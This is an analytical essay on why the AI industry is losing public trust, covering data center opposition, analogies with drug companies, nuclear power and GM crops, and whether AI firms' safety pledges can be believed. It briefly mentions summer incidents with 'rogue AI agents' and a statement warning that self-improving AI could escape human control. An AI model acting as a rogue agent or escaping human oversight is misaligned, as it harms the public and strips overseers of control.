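Local opposition blocked or delayed 48 data center projects worth over $150 billion in 2025, according to a CNBC count reported by Axios. Data Center Watch counted 75 in the first three months of 2026, which suggests a steep rise, though the two counts may have used different definitions. Both combine abandoned projects with delayed ones, so the $150 billion figure overstates the value of the projects stopped permanently.

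Opposition becomes policy largely because officials are afraid of losing their jobs. In April, voters in a Missouri city voted out half of the city council over a $6 billion data center, and the project ended within days. In Piqua, Ohio, a city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data center, residents recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported it.

The same pressure affected Governor Greg Abbott of Texas. In late August, Build American AI held up his approach as a model for other states because he wanted data centers but made companies pay for their own infrastructure. He had already paused new grid approvals, and on 21 September he told the state's environmental regulator to halt data center permits. He still lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had blamed him for the speed of the construction and campaigned for a moratorium until the state passes laws on water, electricity,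 air and property rights.

In Georgia, the political reaction came through electricity bills. Democrats won control of the elected commission that regulates the state's utilities for the first time since 1996, after rising bills became a campaign issue. Governor-elect Keisha Lance Bottoms wants to pause data center construction. So does Hannah Pingree in Maine, where a statewide ban was already moving forward in April. Pingree was still calling for a pause in November, which suggests that the April effort hadn't produced a lasting one. According to Stanciuc, Goldman Sachs estimated that states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45% of planned US capacity.

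The same mood hindered the industry's campaign for a national law. Hashim and Irwin argue that after the summer's incidents with rogue AI agents, overriding state laws without replacing them with equivalent federal rules was no longer politically tenable.

In an NBC News exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community, far more than could ever live near one. Many of them may be worried about job losses or an uncontrollable model, and may oppose data centers because they can vote on zoning but not on what Anthropic or OpenAI releases. A data center moratorium is poorly suited to those worries, because it doesn't make any model safer and the company can train its model somewhere else.

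### What companies promised Mount Pleasant

Mount Pleasant, a village of about 28,000 people in Wisconsin, has heard two rounds of promises about the same land. In 2017 the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn said it would build a display-screen factory there and employ 13,000 people. It ended up employing closer to 1,000. Microsoft later bought much of the site for data centers.

In September 2025 Microsoft said its first data center there would employ about 500 people, rising to about 800 when a second one opened. That is a small number for an investment of more than $7 billion, but it is much more believable. Microsoft planned to open the first building in early 2026, so it is too soon to judge whether the company will reach the full figure. For now, construction has provided more work. Gradient Flow estimates that a typical project supports around 500 well-paid construction jobs for two to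 six years, which is long enough to finish an apprenticeship or buy a house.

The tax revenue looks better. Microsoft was due to pay about $19.6 million in property taxes in 2026, or $700 for every resident of Mount Pleasant. Some of this money has to go toward repaying the village's heavy borrowing to buy land and build roads and water mains for the development Foxconn had promised. The state had protected itself better by tying most of its package of nearly $3 billion to actual hiring and investment. In 2021 it signed a new contract that capped the payments at $80 million.

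The promise about electricity is the hardest to check. Microsoft says the rates it pays will cover the cost of serving its data centers, but household bills also depend on fuel prices, storms and old power plants, so residents can't tell from their bills whether the company has kept its word. They would learn more from the utility's filings with state regulators, which show who is paying for each new plant and transmission line.

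Data center developers who come to Wisconsin now have to answer for Foxconn's broken promise, even though they have no connection to the company. Residents bring it up unprompted, which is evidence that a broken promise can damage local trust for years.

### Broken promises and open costs

Overpromising does not fully explain why AI companies are losing votes, because much of what people object to was never hidden. Nobody promised that data centers would be attractive or quiet. Platformer lists higher electricity bills, constant vibration, greenhouse gas emissions and tax breaks that leave less money for public services among the drawbacks of data centers. AI's demand for memory chips also helped push up the price of MacBooks and iPads by as much as 25%, which people notice wherever they live. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*,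 attributes the November votes to anger over utility costs and pollution.

Some Ohio towns banned data centers before anyone had proposed one there, so no developer could have broken a promise to them. They had watched what happened in neighboring towns and might have been reacting to promises broken elsewhere, but concern about noise and utility bills would be enough to explain the votes.

Secrecy is a third cause. When a council can't say who the developer is or how much electricity the project needs, residents assume the worst, and they feel deceived even if the details turn out to be harmless. Gradient Flow suggests that many companies used nondisclosure agreements out of habit rather than to hide something. That seems plausible, and it means companies could easily fix this problem.

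Distrust and costs also make each other worse. Suppose a data center would add $120 a year to a household's electricity bill, the developer promises to refund all of it, and taxes from the project would save the household $50. A resident who is 90% sure of the refund expects to lose $12 on electricity and gain $38 overall. A resident who is only 20% sure expects to lose $96 on electricity and $46 overall. Both worry about the electricity bill and have heard the same offer, but whether they oppose the project depends on whether they believe the developer.

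Offering more money may not help, because skeptical residents may see a bigger offer as an attempt to buy them off. An automatic refund from the utility, or money the developer deposits before construction, would be worth close to its full value even to someone who trusts nobody.

If broken promises are an important cause of the opposition to data centers, opposition should be stronger in places like Mount Pleasant than in similar towns that never had a project like Foxconn's. If the main cause is the burden on residents, opposition should rise with electricity bills and proximity to a site. Nationally, about 70% of people with no project nearby are also opposed, which doesn't fit either pattern neatly. Many of them probably dislike AI for other reasons and oppose data centers because they are the part of AI people can see.

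### When big promises pay off

Overpromising can also benefit the company for a while. Wisconsin offered Foxconn almost $3 billion because the company promised 13,000 jobs. Texas exempts data centers from sales tax, and the watchdog group Good Jobs First projects that the exemption will cost the state about $3.3 billion. Legislators who expect a technology to transform the economy will worry that delay sends the benefits to another state, and governors bidding against each other have little time to check the forecast.

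Talk of a race with China has the same effect on national policy. If the first country to build very powerful AI gains a permanent advantage, then a safety rule that delays work by three months looks reckless. This argument might be partly right, because AI that helps design its own successors could let the leader extend its lead. But there is no agreed definition of winning. As Gradient Flow notes, a company can always find some benchmark or competitor that makes it appear to be behind, so it can keep arguing against delay indefinitely.

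The industry has had some success with these arguments. In December 2025, weeks after Build American AI launched its campaign for a national law, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The advertising may not have led to the order, since Trump already favored the policy and the industry had other ways to reach him. The Campaign Legal Center points to technology companies' large donations to his inauguration.

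The same forecasts now make companies look rich enough to pay. A company that has told investors its data centers will transform the world economy can't easily tell a town that it has little money. Two years ago, developers asked towns for tax breaks. Now that fewer towns will accept data centers, some local officials think they can refuse subsidies and ask for larger payments instead.

### Are the new rules reasonable?

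Some of these restrictions will block useful things. A town that refuses a data center on a derelict site gives up the tax revenue and perhaps the cleanup. In Janesville, Wisconsin, a closed General Motors plant left contamination that would cost an estimated $30 million to clean up, and a data center developer was willing to pay. Restrictions may also move construction to places with weaker environmental rules, or to countries where residents have no say. And if computing power gets scarcer, banks and governments will outbid small businesses and universities for the best models.

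On the other side, J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen argues that technology companies keep treating an accountability problem as a public relations problem. Branch (2026), in *Brace yourself for the AI public relations blitz*, says that training academies and fellowships can't repair what "years of extraction and broken promises" have damaged. People who think this way see a moratorium as the first time anyone has had to ask their permission, not as hostility to technology. They also believe residents can turn down a project without proving that it is harmful, and that if the benefits go mainly to people elsewhere, the developer has to make the deal worth accepting.

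The rules differ a good deal. Edgewater, Florida, voted to write a ban on data centers into its city charter. The ban blocks a quiet data center that pays all its own costs as well as a noisy one that doesn't, so a developer can't avoid it by behaving well. Hinojosa's proposed moratorium in Texas would end once the state passed certain laws, which gives companies a reason to help write them. The moratorium is easier to defend as a demand for accountability, provided the legislature acts. The session that could pass those laws ends in mid-2027, and a temporary pause that outlasts it would start to look like a ban.

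A state could spare its small towns much of this by setting minimum terms for every project. It could require developers to disclose a project's size and electricity demand before any vote, pay for the grid upgrades it requires, and set aside money to dismantle the building if they leave. Towns could still reject projects, but a village of 28,000 would no longer have to negotiate those protections alone with one of the richest companies in the world.

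## Delivering benefits, and whether that earns trust

Amodei said that "actually curing cancer" would win back trust. No AI company has done that, so nobody can test his claim directly. But AI has delivered other benefits, and other industries have delivered some as large as a cure, so we can look at what happened to their reputations afterward.

### What AI had delivered by December 2026

The most striking results are in mathematics. In November 2026 AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread out. A month earlier, OpenAI's AI had refuted a famous hypothesis about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Few people outside these fields had been waiting for either result.

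In *AI in Science*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Google, which sells AI, helped run the survey. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* gives an example of how a backlog can grow. A team led by the microbiologist José Penadés at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. When Penadés described the problem to a Google AI agent in 2024, it returned five explanations within two days, and the first was his team's own unpublished one. An explanation produced in two days still has to be tested in a laboratory, and it doesn't help patients with resistant infections until someone develops it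 into a treatment.

The economic gains are small so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model to estimate that building data centers had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or very roughly $270 per person. Most of the equipment is imported, which limits the effect. Adding the stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6%. These figures measure extra spending, so they don't show that AI has made anyone more productive. Furman sees some signs of higher productivity, but calls them "debatable and not large". In the survey of 6,000 executives that Angelo cited, about two-thirds used AI, but the vast majority had seen little effect on their operations.

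Some economists think the gains have begun. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported in February that productivity growth had doubled in 2025. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson saw this as the upward part of a "J-curve", in which companies spend years reorganizing around a new technology before it pays off. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, written for the Federal Reserve, thought the same pickup probably came from causes older than generative AI. Their explanation is more convincing for now, because they also found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

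An ordinary person would notice very little of this. People do notice the chatbot on their phone, and may notice that the AI industry's demand for chips has made electronics more expensive. Less visibly, Furman adds, extra spending on data centers in an economy already near full employment pushes up interest rates, which discourages home building.

Laughlin (2026), in *AI Trust Report 2026*, found that trust in the AI industry peaked in October 2025 in Morning Consult's tracking surveys and then slipped, while use kept rising. This suggests that useful products alone don't earn trust. Daily users do seem favorable to AI, however. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) found that two-thirds of them would support a data center in their area. Using AI may have won them over, or people who already liked it may have become daily users, and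 a single survey can't show which.

### The drug industry objection

The strongest objection to Amodei came from the OpenAI employee who replied that people still distrust drug companies despite their constant advances. According to The Next Web, she expected people to judge AI companies on prices, access, lobbying and secrecy as well as results, and to ask who shares the gains and who ends up with power.

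Gallup's polls largely bear her out. Every August, Gallup asks Americans whether they have a positive or negative view of 25 industries. A positive view isn't quite the same as trust, but the question has stayed the same for years. Gallup's *Image Ratings of Several U.S. Industries Tumble* covers the period when the COVID-19 vaccines arrived, and Health Populi and EMARKETER report the most recent figures here:

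| August | Positive view of the drug industry | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 27% | Lowest of the 25 industries |
| 2020 | 34% | Vaccines in development, none yet authorized |
| 2021 | 31% | About half of Americans fully vaccinated |
| 2023 | 18% | Record low |
| 2024 | 20% | Still the lowest |
| 2025 | 28% | Ahead of only the federal government |

The vaccines were a benefit on the scale Amodei has in mind. Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* that the vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths from COVID-19 in their first year. Even the much lower estimate by Ioannidis and colleagues (2025) was about 2.5 million deaths prevented through 2024. Yet the industry's rating was no higher after it delivered the vaccines than while it was still developing them.

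Partisan shifts obscure part of the change in ratings. Between 2020 and 2021, when Trump left office, positive views of the pharmaceutical industry fell from 45% to 24% among Republicans and rose from 23% to 38% among Democrats. The average rating of all 25 industries also fell by six points that year, so the pharmaceutical industry's three-point fall was smaller than average. The vaccines may have helped a little, but the effect didn't last. Gallup's *Retail, Pharmaceutical Industries Slip in Public Esteem* attributed the record low of 2023 to Republicans. Some leading Republicans were criticizing the COVID-19 vaccines at the time, and people who doubt that a vaccine worked won't give its maker credit for delivering it.

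Gallup's ratings don't show why people dislike drug companies, but a 2015 poll by the health research group KFF offers some evidence. Roughly six in ten Americans said the drugs of the previous 20 years had made people's lives better, and roughly seven in ten said drug prices were unreasonable. At least about three in ten must have held both opinions.

Hepatitis C is the nearest thing to a test of Amodei's claim, because drug companies developed a cure for it. Gilead's pill Sovaldi, which went on sale in the United States in December 2013, cured most patients of a liver infection that had been killing thousands of Americans a year. But a standard 12-week course cost $84,000. Many state health programs rationed the pill, and two senators spent 18 months investigating its price. Other companies then angered people further by sharply raising the prices of old medicines, and in 2016 the drug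 industry tied with the federal government for last place in Gallup's ratings.

The public was far more grateful for Jonas Salk's polio vaccine in 1955. Small donations to a charity had paid for much of the research, and Salk had no patent on the result. His case supports Amodei, because the vaccine plainly worked, but also the OpenAI employee, because Salk didn't seem to be getting rich from it. An AI company that found a cancer drug would probably need a drug company to test and sell it. Patients would then get the drug from an industry they already distrust, at a price the AI company might not control unless it had settled the terms beforehand.

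Many people might not notice a cure for cancer. The Argument, an online magazine, points out that "curing cancer" could mean that the disease never comes back, or that survivors live as long as anyone else. The American cancer death rate has fallen by about a third since 1991 because of less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment, and it is hard to think of a company that the public credits for it. Suppose a new drug cured half of the 67,000 or so Americans who learn each year that they have pancreatic cancer. If each survivor had 20 close friends and relatives, about 700,000 people a year, or one American in 500, would see the benefit firsthand, and the rest would hear about it from the news or the company.

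Delivering benefits may still help. The drug industry might be even less popular if it had stopped inventing drugs, and Gallup's *Farming, Computer, Restaurant Industries Lead U.S. Ratings* found that 59% of Americans viewed the computer industry positively in 2025. Any company also starts with little public trust. Saad (2026) reports in *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* that average confidence in national institutions has been below 30% for five years in a row, which fits Amodei's view that the suspicion isn't mainly about AI.

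### Whether AI has to be open

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered Amodei differently. He wrote that the only way forward is AI that is "widely available, shared, and open". He worries about who controls the technology, which a cure would not change. In June 2026 the United States was blocking foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, Fable and Mythos 5. LeCun compared this to banning the printing press (TechCentral.ie, *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*, 2026). He is also backing a project in which many countries would train a leading model together (Belshaw, *On the importance of Open Source AI*, 2026).

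Openness would address several of the complaints against drug companies. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone with enough computers can run the model, and the developer can't withdraw it or raise the price. But nobody can recall a dangerous model either, so openness would hardly reassure someone who fears what strangers might do with it. Amodei also argued, according to Ma, that open models merely shift power to whoever has the most computing capacity and chips. He is right that most people couldn't afford to run the largest models themselves, but they could choose among companies that do, and that competition would limit what any one company could charge.

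It's unclear whether people would trust AI more if it were open. The internet runs on open standards that no company owns, but only 35% of Americans had a positive view of the internet industry in Gallup's 2021 poll. Respondents were probably thinking of Facebook and Google, which suggests that an open technology doesn't make people like the companies that dominate it.

### The poll on specific uses

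Some evidence favors Amodei's emphasis on results over slogans. Scribner (2026), in *5 ways AI is winning over the skeptics*, reported in Axios on a Morning Consult poll of 1,522 American adults, carried out on 15 and 16 September. Respondents reviewed 65 real examples of AI at work, and the share who trusted AI rose from 41% to 55%. These five examples did best, judged by how many people said that each made them trust AI "a lot" or "somewhat" more:

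- A Veterans Affairs tool flagged more than 130,000 veterans at risk and helped connect them to care (56%).
- A fraud detection system caught suspicious transactions before any money left the account (56%).
- A Mayo Clinic tool spotted pancreatic cancer on scans up to three years before diagnosis (55%).
- Google's weather model GraphCast showed how people could get earlier warning of hurricanes, floods and extreme heat (55%).
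- A system at Johns Hopkins cut deaths from sepsis by about 20% (54%).

The order of the five means nothing, since they are within two points of each other and the poll's margin of error is three. The 14-point rise is harder to interpret because every example was positive and Axios mentions no comparison group that answered the questions without seeing the examples. Someone who has just read dozens of success stories can guess what answer the pollster expects, and reading 65 failures might have moved opinion just as far the other way. Axios names no sponsor apart from Morning Consult, which sells companies research about their brands.

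The claimed benefit in the sepsis example needs checking. Roy Adams and colleagues (2022) compared patients whose doctors or nurses confirmed the software's alert within three hours with patients whose alerts went unconfirmed for longer. Staff who confirmed alerts sooner may have given better care in other ways, so the study doesn't prove that the software caused the whole difference. Respondents also said they trusted "AI" more, which is different from trusting OpenAI or Anthropic, and none of these five tools is a chatbot.

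Even a proven medical benefit might not persuade people to rely on AI alone. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, found that 60% of adults were uncomfortable with AI doing tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, while 30% were comfortable. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* describes a poll in which Quinnipiac asked people what they would trust to read medical scans if AI had been proven more accurate than doctors. Only 3% chose AI alone, while 14% chose a doctor alone and 81% chose both. Since 84% chose an answer that included AI, most people seem willing to use it as long as a person is responsible for the result, though a Quinnipiac professor took the responses as a sign of distrust.

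A better version of the Axios poll would show the examples to a random half of respondents and give the others an unrelated article. A month later, it would ask both groups how much they trusted particular companies.

### Nuclear power and "too cheap to meter"

In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a group of science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". He meant that power would cost so little to generate that suppliers could charge a flat fee, as some towns did for water, instead of reading meters. He also predicted an end to famines and much longer lives, claims similar to those some AI executives make today.

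Historians disagree about which technology Strauss had in mind. His biographer Richard Pfau thought he was hinting at fusion, which the commission was then researching in secret. Thomas Wellock, the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, found nothing in Strauss's papers to support this. Most listeners would have thought of fission reactors, the only kind anyone had built. The commission had recently told Congress only that fission reactors might eventually match the cost of ordinary power plants. If Strauss meant fission, he was promising far more than his own agency expected.

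Nuclear power turned out to be expensive. The Congressional Budget Office (2008) found that 75 American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost, on average, about three times their original estimates. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978.

The slogan itself seems to have done little to turn people against nuclear power. In the mid-1970s, 20 years after the speech, its promise had not come true, but polls still found more Americans in favor of building reactors than against it. Opposition overtook support only after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, and it grew after Chernobyl in 1986. Support has since recovered, though Strauss's promise never came true. Gallup found 61% in favor in 2025, a year after a power company in Georgia finished two reactors seven years late and at more than twice the original budget.

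Overpromising did more damage when people acted on a specific figure. In Washington State, a group of public utilities borrowed money to build five reactors and finished only one. In 1983 it defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds. Investors had relied on its cost estimates when they lent the money, so they had a much stronger grievance than people who had only heard a hopeful speech.

The accidents are harder to separate from overpromising, because the nuclear industry had described a serious accident as almost impossible. Three Mile Island released little radiation, and researchers have not found clear evidence that it made people ill. Much of the public's shock probably came from discovering that experts had been too confident.

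It also mattered who controlled the decisions. Until Congress broke it up in 1974, the commission that regulated nuclear power was also responsible for promoting it, which gave people a reason to doubt its reassurances. In 1987, Congress chose Yucca Mountain as the site for burying nuclear waste over Nevada's objections, and the project stalled after decades of resistance. Finnish law gave the local municipality a veto over its waste site, and the council of Eurajoki voted in 2000 to accept the waste. Both communities faced a similar risk, but only Eurajoki could have refused, and it already had jobs and tax revenue from its nuclear reactors.

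### Genetically modified crops and the promise to feed the world

Companies that sell genetically modified (GM) seeds said their crops would help feed a growing population. In the summer of 1998, the American company Monsanto took this argument to Europe in a series of newspaper advertisements. One said that worrying about starving future generations wouldn't feed them, but food biotechnology would. Some of the advertisements also gave contact details for Monsanto's critics.

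The campaign went badly. African delegates to a United Nations food meeting objected to companies using images of their hungry people to sell the technology. In 1999 Britain's Advertising Standards Authority upheld several complaints, partly because Monsanto had presented its own opinions as accepted fact. That October its chief executive, Robert Shapiro, told a Greenpeace conference that the company had probably "irritated and antagonized more people than we have persuaded".

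The campaign probably wasn't the main cause of Europe's hostility, however. European Union surveys show that opposition to GM food rose between 1996 and 1999 across most of the continent, including in countries where Monsanto hadn't advertised. GM food hadn't caused an accident, but in March 1996 the British government, after years of assuring people that British beef was safe, admitted that mad cow disease had probably given people a fatal brain disease. American GM soybeans began arriving that autumn, unlabeled and mixed with ordinary ones, so people who had just learned to doubt official assurances about food couldn't tell whether they were eating the new crop.

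One GM food did sell well. In February 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling a clearly labeled GM tomato purée that cost less per gram than the ordinary kind, and shoppers had bought about 1.8 million cans by late 1997. Shoppers could choose whether to buy GM food because of the label, and they shared in its benefits through the lower price. But by 1999 public opinion had turned so strongly against GM food in general that the supermarkets dropped the purée.

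The crops later delivered substantial benefits, though less than the advertisements suggested. Klümper and Qaim (2014) combined 147 studies and found that adopting GM crops had raised yields by 22% on average, cut pesticide use by 37% and raised farmers' profits by 68%, with larger gains in yield and profit in developing countries. The US National Academies (2016) found no evidence that the crops were riskier to eat than non-GM crops, but also no sign that they had sped up the growth of American yields. People remained suspicious. When Pew surveyed 20 countries and territories in 2019 and 2020, a median of 48% thought GM food unsafe to eat and 13% thought it safe.

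This record earned so little trust partly because farmers and seed companies got most of the visible gains, while European shoppers saw no difference in the price or taste of bread. Patents and a technique for making seeds sterile added to the suspicion that a few firms would control the food supply. Monsanto was trying to buy the company that owned the technique, but it promised in 1999 not to sell sterile seeds and has kept its word.

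Two later crops offer a rough test of LeCun's argument for sharing. In Bangladesh, a public institute has distributed an insect-resistant eggplant since 2014, and farmers may save and replant the seed. A randomized trial by Ahmed and colleagues (2021) found that it raised yields by about half, and tens of thousands of farmers now grow it. In the Philippines, public researchers developed Golden Rice, which supplies vitamin A, and poor farmers would have paid no license fee. That removed the complaint about profits, but a court stopped the rice's cultivation in 2024 after farmers' and environmental groups argued that regulators hadn't shown it was safe.

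Medicine made from genetically modified organisms met much less resistance. Companies have used modified bacteria to make human insulin since 1982, and few diabetics object to the method, though many object to the price. In the United States, a vial of Eli Lilly's Humalog cost $21 in the late 1990s and more than $270 two decades later, and patients protested outside insulin makers' offices. Lilly announced in 2023 that it would cut the price by 70%.

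## Making safety commitments that can be believed

Monsanto's promise not to sell sterile seeds was easy to check, because any farmer who replanted saved seeds would have found out within a season if the company had broken it. Few promises about AI safety are as easy to check. If a company says it will test every model for dangerous abilities before release, outsiders who see a model released still can't see whether the company tested it.

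### Why outsiders discount a safety promise

Employees are often the only people who could report a breach, and some have signed agreements not to criticize the company. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) faults Meta for enforcing such an agreement. According to a forum summary, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, Anthropic put similar clauses in its severance agreements and backed off only after critics attacked OpenAI for the same practice.

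Competition also rewards a company for breaking its word. A developer that skips three months of testing can release its model three months earlier, and rivals who expect this have a reason to skip their own tests. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* calls the result a "vicious cycle", in which looser commitments speed up development and faster development encourages companies to loosen their commitments further.

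The company can also rewrite its promise by editing a policy on its website, and nobody else has to agree, whereas a builder needs the customer's consent to extend a deadline. Ortutay (2026) points out in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that Google's motto "Don't Be Evil", which the company put in its 2004 investor prospectus, had no legal force.

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* when it takes no money or effort to make and the speaker faces no penalty if it is false. Cheap talk can still be informative when speaker and listener want the same thing, as when a driver signals a turn. It is much less informative when the speaker benefits from being believed whether or not the statement is true. A *costly signal* is an act that an insincere speaker would find too burdensome to imitate. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 that such signals work only if they are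 more burdensome for the insincere than for the sincere, so an act isn't convincing just because it was burdensome.

Suppose a company would gain $50 million from being believed when it promises outside testing before every release. A sincere company has a 2% chance of breaking the promise by accident, and an insincere one has a 60% chance of breaking it. If making the promise requires only a press release, both will make it. Now suppose each must also deposit $200 million, which it loses if it breaks the promise. The sincere company expects to lose $4 million and still comes out ahead. The insincere one expects to lose $120 million, so it will either not make the promise or start doing the tests, and the public is better off in both cases.

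A deposit of $50 million wouldn't be enough, because the insincere company would expect to lose only $30 million and could profit by bluffing. It could also profit by bluffing with the $200 million deposit if outsiders detect only one breach in four. A large penalty therefore does little good unless somebody can inspect what the company does.

### OpenAI's 20% of compute

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team led by its cofounder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, a problem OpenAI called *superalignment*. OpenAI committed computing power to the work: "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team.

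About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never got this compute. According to Quartz, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. One person said the company had never made clear whether it meant 20% each year or 5% a year for four years. According to Tech Brew's summary, the New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team had received only around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

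Even 2% is hard to judge, because OpenAI pledged a share of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. Suppose that was enough for 100 million chip-hours a year. The team would then have been due either 20 million or 5 million a year, depending on how the pledge is read. If OpenAI's supply later grew to 250 million, 5 million would be 2% of it. Few people who heard the announcement would have expected so little, but the wording allows it.

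When US senators asked about the pledge in the summer of 2024, OpenAI replied that it was still upholding it. Altman described it as a commitment to devote at least 20% of computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company. This was a different promise from the original announcement, which had introduced one team to work on one problem. "Safety efforts" could include much else, such as stopping a chatbot from insulting people.

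OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months and then counted other teams' work toward the pledge. It can also say that the four years don't end until July 2027, but outsiders have good reason to treat its conduct as a breach unless it publishes figures that show otherwise.

### Google's late safety report

Google had made two sets of promises before it released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. In 2023 it told the White House that it would "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". At a summit in Seoul in 2024, it promised "public transparency" about its safety work and promised to disclose "how, if at all, external actors", such as governments, took part.

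Google released a new AI model without a safety report, as Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported two weeks later in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. Google explained that the release was experimental, but the public could already use the model, and Google was advertising it as its most intelligent one. Google published a short report in April but did not state in it whether any government had tested the model.

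That August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter of protest (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). In the letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI (2025), they called the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". Google said it was keeping its commitments. It also told Time magazine that it had given the model to Britain's AI Security Institute only after the release.

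It can be disputed whether the late report was a breach, since neither set of promises included a deadline. But Google at least defeated the purpose of the promise, because a report that arrives weeks after people have started using a model can't help them decide whether to use it. Testing by the British institute after release wasn't a clear breach either, because the Seoul text included outside evaluators only "as appropriate".

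Google's silence about government testing is harder to defend. Reporters had asked directly whether any government had tested the model, and Google didn't tell them. Because the promise included the words "if at all", Google could have kept it by saying that none had.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. The policy set out levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards a model at each level would need. According to a sentence PC Gamer quotes from the policy, this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety measures fall behind. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment.

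Anthropic dropped the commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. A board member wrote that the new system allowed more flexible responses than "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said the new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* would reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now provides for a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside reviews of those reports. It also recommends measures for the whole industry. The public should therefore learn more about the dangers than before, but it has lost the promise that Anthropic would stop if it couldn't handle them.

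The policy allowed this revision, as anyone who had read all of it would have known. From the start, it had said that Anthropic could change it with its board's approval, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission. Since October 2024, it had also said that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards.

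Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely nevertheless think it broke its word. Some of them concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. These critics have a point if people relied on the pledge, because Scanlon's principle would then entitle those people to a timely warning. People may have joined Anthropic because of the pledge, and GovAI notes that policies of this kind became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic explained the change on the day it took effect, too late for anyone to object beforehand.

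Anthropic's explanation also raises the question of whether it overpromised in 2023. OpenAI and Google were already racing to build better models, so a pledge to stop alone was always going to be hard to keep. If Anthropic would keep it only while rivals were also being careful, the first version should have said so prominently.

Seven months after the change, Anthropic cited the policy in response to Jacob Coxon's accusations. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* described the policy as setting out "when to slow development or strengthen safeguards", but did not mention that the commitment to pause had gone.

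### The November statement and Anthropic's answer

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It says the company uses its safety branding to court investors, employees and the public, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

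The signers included AI safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, lists three charges from the center's announcement: that Anthropic pitches self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, that it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The statement also says Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges". "Quietly" better fits a change made in May 2025, eight days before the launch of Claude Opus 4, when Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer required protecting that model against sophisticated insiders. The word doesn't fit the February change, which the company announced in a public post. Anthropic does publish every version of the policy, including three more between April and May 2026. It provides a marked-up comparison with each of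 those three but not with version 3.0, probably because so much of the text was new.

A spokesperson later told Nolan that Anthropic "has sought to create a race to the top on safety" (*Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026), meaning that it tries to push competitors to be more careful by setting an example. This describes a strategy but doesn't address any of the three charges.

Amodei had given a much fuller answer in October to similar criticism from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the answer, in which he listed things Anthropic had done in the past year that helped safety and cost it money. It had supported California's SB 53, filtered out dangerous biology, delayed Mythos, clashed with the Department of War and refused to sell to companies based in China. He defended the revised policy as necessary for flexibility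 and accepted that the company had handled some other matters badly.

Mowshowitz agrees that these acts were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic into several of them. The refusal to sell to Chinese companies is fairly good evidence of sincerity. It could have been meant to please Washington, but a company with that as its main goal would probably not have picked a fight with the Department of War.

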